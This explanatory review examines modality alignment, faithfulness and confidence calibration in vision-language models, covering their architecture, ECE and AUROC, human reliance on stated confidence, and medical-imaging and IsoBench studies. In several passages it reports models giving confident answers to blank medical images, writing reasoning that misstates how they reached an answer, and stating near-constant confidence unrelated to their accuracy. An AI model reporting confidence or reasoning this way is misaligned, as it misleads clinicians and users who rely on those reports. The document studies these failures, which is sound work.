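# Modality alignment and faithfulness as requirements for trustworthy multimodal AI systems

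## How vision-language models see, reason and report confidence

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph, a chart or a medical scan and ask a question about it. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and give a confidence figure such as "90%" when asked. Researchers who study whether such output deserves trust now ask for two properties, modality alignment and faithfulness.

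Modality alignment means that a model treats the same content alike whether it arrives as an image or as text. Faithfulness means that a report, such as a written explanation or a confidence figure, reflects what produced the answer rather than merely sounding plausible. Grounding means that an output depends on the image the user supplied. The better-known sense of "alignment" in AI research, bringing a model's behaviour into line with human values, is used in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) but not here.

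In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied how well the confidence that vision-language models state matches their accuracy. They called "modality alignment and model faithfulness" fundamentally important for reliable systems of this kind.

### One question about one image

One task in that study shows the whole process. The model sees a graph of numbered nodes joined by arrows, each labelled with its capacity as a green whole number. It has to find the largest flow from node 0 to node 2 that doesn't exceed any arrow's capacity. Under the prompt's instructions, it must reason step by step, then fill in one field with its answer and another with its confidence, from 0% to 100%. The sample output in the prompt gives 12 as the answer and 80% as the confidence.

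A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A picture has to take the same form before the model can use it. In most designs an image encoder, a separate neural network with its own earlier training on pictures, divides the image into a grid of small patches and produces a vector for each. A second and usually much smaller network, the connector or projector, converts these vectors to the format of the language model. It may also shorten the list. According to Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, the open model LLaVA passes on all 576 patch vectors of an image, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL merges each block of four and passes on 144. Li and colleagues write the complete model as

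$$\mathrm{VLM}(x,\sigma)=\mathrm{LM}\big(\mathrm{FLAT}(\mathrm{CONN}(\psi(x)),\,\phi(\sigma))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\sigma$ is the text of the question, $\psi$ is the image encoder, CONN is the connector, and $\phi$ turns text into vectors. FLAT joins the two lists of vectors end to end, and the language model LM takes the result as input.

Designs vary. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts with an extra route, by which features from three depths of the encoder also enter the first three layers of the language model. Some recent models, Gemma 4 12B among them, drop the separate encoder and feed patches of pixels to the language model through a light conversion step, as Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) explain in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*

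In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the vectors representing image patches sit in the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". The model then produces text one token at a time. For each new token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, using the patch vectors, the question and the text it has already written. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier item influences this computation.

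In the graph task, the model might first copy the capacities from the arrows and then add up flows. The text it writes between the question and the answer is the reasoning trace. The model then generates its answer, "12", and its confidence, "80%", token by token in the same way as the trace, without a separate mechanism that measures and reports its certainty.

### Where the image can drop out

A language model learns from text what answers usually look like, so it can often produce a plausible one without using the image. Ge and colleagues tested how much models used the image by replacing it with a uniform grey one of the same size and measuring how much worse they became at predicting the accompanying text. They trained small models without an image encoder. On scanned documents, one model's prediction error fell during training from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a standard unit for such errors),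 but the grey image never raised the error by more than 0.11, so almost all of the improvement came from predicting language better. Larger public models without an encoder do much better. On the same documents, the arrangement of the page alone reduced the error of Gemma 4 12B and two other model families by between 0.53 and 0.76 nats. The experiment shows that a model can improve at a task about images while hardly using them, although small models early in training are a poor guide to finished products.

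Visual detail can also be lost in the connector between the encoder and the language model. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. In one example, LLaVA was asked "What is the fifth number?" about a photograph and answered "18" when the number was 8. The patches containing that 8 were among the ten that the network reconstructed worst. Across many questions, poor reconstruction of the relevant patches was associated with wrong answers in LLaVA and Idefics2, though not clearly in Qwen2.5-VL.

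How much the connector is to blame is open to dispute. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier lost less than 2% of its performance when it read LLaVA 13B's image features after the connector instead of before. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests that the problem arises later. In three models, simple probes recovered the positions of objects from the image encoder with 100% accuracy, but did worse on the layers of the language model. Most likely, the gist of a picture reaches the language model, but fine or spatial detail may be lost in the connector or be hard for the language model to use. Li and colleagues concede that their method cannot fully distinguish information the connector lost from information their reconstruction network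 failed to recover.

The image's influence changes again during reasoning. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) found that attention to the image in eight open models peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while attention to the model's own text grows. Attention is only an indirect sign of influence, so they also deleted every image token partway through the response. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 50.9% of a set of visual logic problems with the image present throughout, 34.4% when it was deleted after 50 tokens, and 49.1% when it was deleted after 200. Most other combinations of model and test showed the same pattern. Qwen3-VL-32B was an exception on the logic problems, where deletion after 200 tokens still lowered its score by more than five percentage points.

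This decline in attention to the image is not necessarily a fault. A model that has copied the capacities correctly from the graph can finish the calculation from the text it has written. But if it has copied one wrongly, the later steps build on the written number and attend little to the arrow. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) calls the same decline "visual forgetting" and treats it as a defect. It reports that showing the image again or prompting the model to look back sharply increased attention to the image and improved reasoning.

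The reasoning trace has usually settled the answer before the model writes it in the answer field. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered "3 inches" when the correct answer was 2. The probability the model assigned to the wrong figure rose as the trace approached it, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. The model states its confidence last. That statement may draw on the image, the trace or the answer, or on none of them, since a model that routinely writes "90%" would produce the same text.

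### Three ways to get a confidence figure

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the certainty a model writes in its answer. The user gets it by asking the model, as in the graph task. This works with any model, which is useful because most deployed systems do not reveal their token probabilities, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* However, the stated figure can change with the wording of the request.

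Experimenters compute internal confidence from the probabilities a model gave its output tokens, regardless of how confident the model says it is. The simplest version multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer, excluding the reasoning trace. If "12" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.72. Longer answers get lower products just because they contain more tokens, so researchers often average over the length. Another version shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Welch and colleagues call this version "self-reported confidence", but this report counts it as internal because it is computed from token probabilities, not from what the model writes.

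Agreement across repeated samples measures confidence without asking the model how certain it is or requiring access to its probabilities. The experimenter runs the same input several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculates the share of runs that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten runs give the answer 12, agreement is 70%. Welch and colleagues used ten runs, so the model had to generate ten responses instead of one, which is the method's drawback.

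Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement can differ for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating token probabilities and stated confidence as interchangeable, since either one can match a model's accuracy well while the other does not. Welch and colleagues found that written reasoning raised the probabilities of the answer tokens for both right and wrong answers, but did not systematically raise agreement. There is also no settled ranking of the three measures. Earlier comparisons on text-only models variously favoured each of them, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one performs best can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay fixed.

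Researchers have more recently begun to study what a model's stated confidence draws on internally. Kumaran and colleagues did so mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using questions without images and with reasoning switched off. They found a representation of confidence just after the answer, before the model writes its rating. When they copied that representation from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The representation also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so stated confidence in this setting was more than an empty habit or a readout of those probabilities. The experiment does not show whether the same holds when the answer depends on an image and follows a long reasoning trace.

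### Scoring confidence: calibration, ECE and AUROC

A single answer is right or wrong, so nobody can check an 80% on one case. The check needs many answers. A model has good calibration if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

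$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share of those that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Zero is perfect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
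|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.09, all of it from overconfidence in the upper group. By comparison, most models without specifically visual reasoning scored above 0.25 on most of the tests that Xuan and colleagues ran in 2025. A known weakness of ECE is that overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out, so the result depends partly on where the experimenter sets the bin boundaries.

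A graver limitation appears if the same model, with the same 69 correct answers, writes "69%" under every one of them. Its ECE is now exactly zero. Its confidence is also useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. The measure that exposes this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the full formula, in which a tie counts as half a win:

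$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(C^{+}>C^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+}=C^{-})$$

$C^{+}$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and $C^{-}$ that of a randomly chosen incorrect one. If every answer has a confidence of 69%, every draw is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The model in the table does slightly better. Its 69 correct and 31 incorrect answers form 2,139 pairs; the correct answer has the higher confidence in 720 of them and ties in 1,059, giving an AUROC of about 0.58. Conversely, a model that reported 95% confidence for each correct answer and 85% for each incorrect one would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but an ECE of about 0.30.

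Calibration therefore measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, while AUROC measures how well that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Selective answering, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person, requires this ranking. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the table would answer 60 questions and get 75% of them right, up from 69% overall. If it reported 69% confidence every time, any threshold would let through either all of its answers or none.

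## Why agreement between seeing, reasoning and reporting is argued to matter

Selective answering gives the argument for agreement its practical point: a hospital that refers scans with low stated confidence needs the low figures to fall on the scans that the model reads badly. Xuan and colleagues don't argue at any length for the importance they give to modality alignment and faithfulness, but one can write out the reasoning behind such a view as four premises:

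1. People and automatic referral rules act on the model's report, not on the image.
2. A report can guide action in a new case only if it varies with what the model had to go on in that case.
3. In vision-language models, what the model takes from the image, its reasoning trace and its report can come apart.
4. Average benchmark scores do not reveal when they do.

If all four premises are true, good average scores do not justify relying on any single report, and someone has to check whether the steps behind it agree. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some hold only in a weaker form than stated above.

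### People and referral rules act on the report

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how showing an AI's confidence changes what people do. They asked 126 participants to identify where photographs of cities were taken, choosing from three options for each. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, and only its average confidence differed between them.

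| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

The advice was equally accurate in all three groups, so the percentage itself changed how often people took it. In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three quarters now recognised the mismatch, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, including the good ones, and did no better overall.

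Written explanations have a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers and explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to text-only questions. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right from wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Participants were less confident in an answer when its explanation opened with "I am not sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

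Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced professionals who have the image in front of them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms next to suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic, because the experimenters first built up trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. There is also some evidence that training helps professionals judge for themselves. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases that included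 an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was misleading, early-stage residents chose the right management in 45% of cases instead of 77%, but advanced residents barely changed, from 91% to 89%. These residents read descriptions of the images and did not see the images themselves.

The objection does not apply to automatic rules, which use only the score. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes selective answering with a confidence threshold as the usual form in medical imaging. Such a rule can make better use of confidence than people can. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles and the answers of an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who also saw the AI's probabilities solved 60.5%, not significantly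 more than those who saw only its answer. The researchers then applied a rule to the same responses that used the AI's answer if its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the person's. This solved 69.5%. They devised the rule afterwards, from 20 participants, so the figure is only indicative. The probabilities also came from a specialised puzzle-solving network, not from a stated confidence. Because such a rule depends on confidence scores, its accuracy would be just as sensitive to bad ones.

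### A useful report varies with the case

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 images, of which 800 are clear and 200 are blurred. Each model answers correctly on 90% of the clear images and 40% of the blurred ones, giving 720 + 80 = 800 correct answers. Model A's stated confidence is always 80%, while Model B's is 90% on clear images and 40% on blurred ones. A hospital accepts answers with at least 70% confidence and refers the rest to a doctor.

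| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Images answered | 1,000 | 800 |
| Images referred | 0 | 200 |
| Errors among the answers | 200 | 80 |

Some of B's advantage comes from answering fewer questions. If the hospital took 200 of A's cases at random and gave them to a doctor, A would still make about 160 errors on the rest. The remaining difference, from 160 to 80, comes from referring the right cases. B would have answered 80 of its 200 referred images correctly, so referral reduces total errors only if the doctor gets more than 40% of these blurred images right, perhaps by ordering a new scan.

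Google's MedGemma-27b has behaved very much like model A. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) had it classify 10,004 small images of colon tissue. It gave the same confidence for 96% of them, and its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.499, about chance level. Gemma-3-27b, the general model from which Google developed MedGemma, reached 0.70 with the same prompt. MedGemma's confidence was more useful with a differently structured prompt, so the near-constant scores depended on both the model and the prompt.

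A model's confidence can also vary without tracking how difficult the case is. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models whether slices from brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Qwen3.6-27B found nearly twice the share of the largest lesions as of the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. On scans of patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, none of the eight models had a confidence threshold above which at most 5% of its answers were wrong. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep its answers on 24% of the slices, and every other model on at most 2.5%. The correct labels came from outlines of treated tumours rather than a radiologist's reading of each slice, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable answers. The 5% result still held for the four models that the researchers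 rechecked using only large lesions and slices well away from any lesion.

Model A's 80% is an honest figure if the model cannot tell blurred images from clear ones, because it then has no better figure to give. A hospital choosing between two products may want exactly that number, so the premise applies only to decisions about individual cases. But the model does not need to state its confidence for the hospital to compare products, since a tester could measure the 80% once and publish it with the product.

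### The steps can come apart

A model can lose visual detail, miscopy a number or write "90%" out of habit. It can also produce a reasoning trace that misstates what led to its answer. Even when the model notices a problem, its report may not change. In an experiment by Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (*Conviction Without Evidence*, 2026), a frontier model was given blank pictures instead of medical images. It remarked on this in 35 of 60 exam questions, but confidently answered 29 of those 35 anyway.

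Few people dispute that a model's stated reasons can differ from how it reached its answer. The objection that is harder to answer is that this is also true of human experts, and we trust them. A radiologist may recognise a disease at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards. Steyvers and colleagues point to research showing that people overrate an option once they have chosen it. According to Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, speakers also adjust how certain they sound for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. They hedge out of politeness or in front of a superior, and overstate their confidence to persuade.

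Trust in experts, however, depends on their qualifications, their record and the consequences they face for mistakes, as well as on what they say about their own reasoning. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident speakers persuaded listeners at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. A language model has no reputation at stake in a conversation, and its user sees the response but not the process or intention behind it.

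Challenging a model's answer is also a poor way to tell whether the model had visual evidence for it. Felizzi and colleagues asked their model whether it was sure and told it to reconsider, without offering any argument. It changed 62.5% of its answers when it had the real image and 51.8% when it had a blank one, so changing an answer was not a sign that the model lacked evidence.

These differences show that a model needs some substitute for an expert's accountability, but not that the substitute has to be a faithful report. A long, well-audited record of correct answers might work as well. Treating a model's confidence as testimony, like a doctor's word, would need a separate argument.

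### Average scores can hide the difference

Models A and B have the same accuracy and ECE, so those scores cannot show which one to use for referral. Accuracy alone can mislead in practice. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six models on brain scans and found that the most accurate was also the most confident when wrong. Depending on the model, 33% to 46% of answers were high-confidence errors.

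However, AUROC is also an average score, and it distinguishes A from B, as does counting the errors above the threshold. The premise is true of accuracy and ECE, but too broad if it means every number a benchmark could report.

AUROC would not show whether a model's confidence depends on blur or on something that happens to accompany it. Suppose that all 200 blurred images come from one old camera, which prints its name in the corner. A third model, C, gives 40% confidence whenever the name appears and 90% otherwise. On these 1,000 images, C matches B on every score in the table. Then the hospital buys a new camera that also produces blurred images but prints no name. C gives 90% confidence on these images but gets only 40% of them right. None of the original scores would have revealed this problem. To tell B from C, a tester has to change the blur and the name separately and see which one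 changes the confidence.

A natural objection is that the system can instead be tested on the population where it will work, and tested continually. Breast-cancer screening offers strong support for this objection. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. An AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and warned radiologists who were about to pass a highly suspicious one. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Even so, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, against 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back for further tests. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the researchers had to correct for that choice statistically.

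The Swedish MASAI trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning 105,915 women to screening with AI or standard screening with two readers. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that screening with the AI was no worse than standard screening, measured by cancers that appear between screenings. Nobody in either country had to show that the scores faithfully reflected how the AI had reached them.

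The objection seems right for systems like these. Both answer one question about one kind of image, in screening programmes large enough to measure the outcome, and radiologists still read the examinations. A general vision-language model handles a wide range of questions and images, and few of these uses will ever be tested in a trial of this size.

Results from one population can also be badly wrong for another. In the brain-scan study by Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, InternVL2.5-8B gave the right answer on 96% of slices from healthy volunteers, so it met the 5% error limit without referring any slices. Among the glioma patients, it recognised only 42% of the slices with a lesion. Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong 17% of the time in the patient sample, where 70% of slices had a lesion. The researchers calculated that 81% of its "tumour" answers would be wrong if only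 10% of slices had a lesion.

Reported confidence that follows the evidence can remain useful in a population that nobody has tested, but only if the model's accuracy on each kind of image stays the same. In the invented hospital, if half of the images were blurred instead of a fifth, both models' accuracy would fall to 65%. Model A's stated confidence would stay at 80%, so its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.15. Model B's ECE would stay at 0, provided that it still got 90% of clear images and 40% of blurred ones right.

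### Necessary, sufficient or useful evidence

Agreement is not a general requirement for trust, if "requirement" means that nobody should trust a system without it. The screening trials give good grounds for trusting an AI whose internal steps nobody has compared. Claims about calibration often treat it as a requirement in this strong sense. Steyvers and colleagues write that language models "must be well calibrated" to earn human trust, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that trust requires reliability, which depends on calibration. However, anyone who uses stated confidence to decide which cases to refer does need it to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Model A, whose ECE is perfect, shows that calibration alone does not guarantee this.

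Agreement between a model's steps is not enough to make it trustworthy. A model that miscopies a capacity in the graph task may still add up the flows correctly and state high confidence in the result, so that every step agrees with the one before but the answer is wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes medical examples in which a model invents visual findings, reasons from what is usual in language, and gives coherent but incorrect answers. A model can also report its uncertainty well but be bad at the task. In the colon-tissue experiment by Sinhal and colleagues, Gemma-3's confidence was more informative than MedGemma's, but it classified only 35.5% of the images correctly, against MedGemma's 40.6%. The researchers considered both models too inaccurate to use.

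The evidence best supports treating agreement as a useful but fallible sign that an answer is correct. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its trace, answer and confidence agree in 95% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Agreement then raises the chance that an answer is correct only from 80% to 84%, while disagreement lowers it to 40%. In this example, a mismatch is a good reason to refer the case, but a match adds little. If wrong answers showed agreement as often as right ones, because the trace and confidence followed the same misreading of the image, checking for agreement would not help tell them apart.

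## Modality alignment: the same content as image and as text

When a model misreads an image, its trace, answer and confidence can all reflect the same mistake. Giving the model the same content as text can expose the misreading. If it finds the right flow from a written list of capacities but the wrong one from a picture of the same graph, it can evidently do the calculation, so the problem is how it handles the picture. Researchers use "modality alignment" and related terms for these comparisons, but they do not all compare the same thing.

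### Three senses of alignment

The oldest sense of modality alignment concerns a model's internal vectors. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. In training, it learns to give each image a vector closer to its own caption's than to other captions'. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that images still occupy one region of the shared space and texts another, a separation they called the "modality gap". Part of the gap exists before training, because each untrained encoder puts all its vectors in a narrow cone and the two cones lie apart, and training then keeps the two groups separate.

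Alignment can also mean that a model gives the same answers to equivalent inputs. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this. A model that gets 70% of questions right from text and 70% from images may get different questions right in each format, and its answers could match on as few as 40% of all the questions.

The kind of alignment that matters most for trusting a model's confidence figures is good calibration on both images and text. Xuan and colleagues studied this by comparing a model's expected calibration error (ECE) on images with its ECE on equivalent text.

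### Why equal confidence is the wrong target

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly from text but only 60% from images. If its stated confidence is 90% in both formats, its ECE on the images is 0.30. If its stated confidence is 75% in both, its ECE is 0.15 on each. Its confidence and calibration error then match across formats, even though 75% is too low for text and too high for images. With these accuracies, a well-calibrated model's stated confidence would average 90% for text and 60% for images.

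The same applies to a single question. A model that reaches the same answer from the image and the text may have good reason to state less confidence in the answer from the image, because it could have misread the image. Treating the same content alike therefore cannot require the model to state equal confidence when one version is harder for it.

A model can also have a similar expected calibration error (ECE) on images and text and still be poorly calibrated on both. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, an open model that Xuan and colleagues tested, had an ECE of 0.411 on images and 0.372 on text.

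### How Xuan and colleagues compared the formats

Xuan and colleagues divided their models into three groups. The instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, were trained to follow instructions but not specially trained in long reasoning. The text reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, reason at length in words. The visual reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can also use images in their reasoning.

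The researchers tested these models in three settings. In the general setting, each text question came with an image or a video. The benchmarks covered university subjects (MMMU-Pro), video, factual knowledge and mathematics. In the embedded-instruction setting, the image contained the whole MMMU-Pro question, so the model had to read the question from the image.

The semantically aligned setting used 1,887 problems from *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), covering mathematical functions, science, graph algorithms and chess. Each problem has an image and at least one text version that is supposed to be isomorphic to it, meaning that either can be converted into the other without losing information. In the graph task described earlier, which is one of these problems, the text version replaces the drawing with an adjacency matrix, a table giving the capacity from each node to every other.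 The rest of the prompt is almost identical.

The table gives the ECE for six of the models.

| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro | MathVista (maths) | IsoBench, images | IsoBench, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 0.047 | 0.242 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 0.174 | 0.388 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 0.245 | 0.474 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 0.321 | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
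| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Instruction-tuned | 0.392 | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.492 | 0.482 | 0.411 | 0.372 |

Of the ten models tested on IsoBench, only o3 had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on images than on text. When the question appeared inside the image, accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini, and the instruction-tuned models had ECEs above 0.4. Xuan and colleagues concluded that reasoning suited to the modality, such as thinking with images, is critical for reliable confidence.

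Image input does not always worsen calibration. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that vision-language models given only text were severely miscalibrated, even where their accuracy remained fairly high.

### Accuracy accounts for much of the difference

Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 53.7% of the IsoBench image problems correctly and had an ECE of 0.431. If it was overconfident throughout, as the results suggest, its average stated confidence was about 97%. A model that stated 97% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.43 at 54% accuracy on images and 0.20 at 77% accuracy on text, almost exactly the difference in the table. A model may therefore state nearly the same high confidence in both formats and make more errors on images, so the gap in ECE does not prove that it estimates its uncertainty differently when it works from images.

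The results by subject fit this explanation. In mathematics, the text versions were easy, so near-certainty was justified, and the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B was only 0.008 on text, compared with 0.353 on images. In chess, which includes puzzles that even the strongest models solved less than 10% of the time, its ECE was 0.724 on images and still 0.534 on text.

The text and image versions of the chess problems are also not fully equivalent. For text, Xuan and colleagues used PGN, a format that records the moves of a game. A reader can work out the final position from the moves, but not the moves from a picture of the final position. This matters when the task is to say who won. In Fu and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4 Turbo identified the outcome in 85.7% of games from the moves and 54.3% from the picture. With FEN, a text format that describes only the position, its accuracy was 50.4%, so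 text no longer had an advantage.

o3's apparently better calibration on images also depends on pooling the subjects. Its image ECEs for the four subjects were 0.088, 0.162, 0.094 and 0.034, which average about 0.095 when weighted by the number of problems. The ECE for all subjects together was far lower, at 0.037, because overconfidence in some subjects and underconfidence in others cancelled out. The same weighted average for text is about 0.088. Subject by subject, o3 was therefore about equally well calibrated in the two formats, which is a good result but not evidence of an advantage on images.

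### Whether thinking with images explains o3's calibration

The visual reasoning group contains only two models, both closed and from OpenAI. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine why these models did better. Any difference in training between o3 and the other models could be responsible, including training unrelated to images.

On the text versions of the chess problems, o3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.106, compared with 0.425 for o1 and 0.460 for GPT-4.1. These versions had no image to reason with, so o3 seems to have been better calibrated in general, at least in chess.

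The group's advantage isn't uniform either. On MathVista, o4-mini had an ECE of 0.388, only slightly better than the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 0.418. On the science images in IsoBench, o3 was slightly worse calibrated than o1, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct. Text reasoning didn't always help, since o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4.1 on MMMU-Pro but worse on the IsoBench images. Welch, Konuk and Smith found that written reasoning can also raise internal confidence in wrong answers.

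Xuan and colleagues asked whether stated confidence stays consistent when the same information comes in different formats. Comparing the expected calibration error (ECE) for each format doesn't answer that for individual problems. A model could be right on 90% of one half of the text problems and 60% of the other half, and state those confidences. If the accuracies and confidences swap between the halves when the problems are shown as images, the ECE is zero in both formats, but the model's confidence changes on every problem. To detect this, a tester would have to compare confidence and correctness between the text and image versions of each problem.

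The study also did not measure faithfulness, which its abstract calls important. A low ECE does not show that the model's confidence was based on its input.

### Asking for visual confidence first

Xuan and colleagues also tried to improve calibration with a prompt in two rounds. In the first round, the model describes the image in detail and states its confidence, without attempting the task. In the second, it solves the problem and states a confidence that takes its earlier assessment into account. They called this Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting and tested it on the IsoBench images with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. For the 72B model, the results were:

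| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| Several candidate answers, keeping the most confident | 51.1% | 0.447 |
| Answer first, then a separate request for confidence | 52.3% | 0.402 |
| Visual confidence first | 57.0% | 0.365 |

The ECE fell by 0.066, and accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, the rise in accuracy would account for half of the fall in ECE, and average stated confidence would have dropped only from about 97% to about 94%, while the model was right 57% of the time.

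For the 7B model, the new prompt reduced the ECE from 0.467 to 0.424, but just asking for confidence separately after the answer gave 0.436. It is also unclear which part of the prompt helped. Describing the image before solving the problem might improve accuracy even if the model never rated its description. Still, the method requires only a new prompt, and it improved accuracy and calibration in both models.

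### Same answers in newer benchmarks

On IsoBench (2024), Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was 28.7 percentage points lower with images than with text, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 18.7 points lower. Much newer models still show differences, though smaller ones, on ChemArgus (2026), whose creators wrote text descriptions to match the real figures in its chemistry problems. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the figures, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.0 points higher. Claude Opus 5 did worse with figures on whole problems but 3.2 points better with them on single steps.

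Accuracy alone does not show whether a model gives the same answer when a question is presented as an image and as text. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,200 multiple-choice questions in four fields that have standard notations in both formats. In music, for example, a melody can be shown as sheet music or written in a text code. GPT-5 was 80.4% accurate with text and 63.2% with images, but the difference varied greatly by field.

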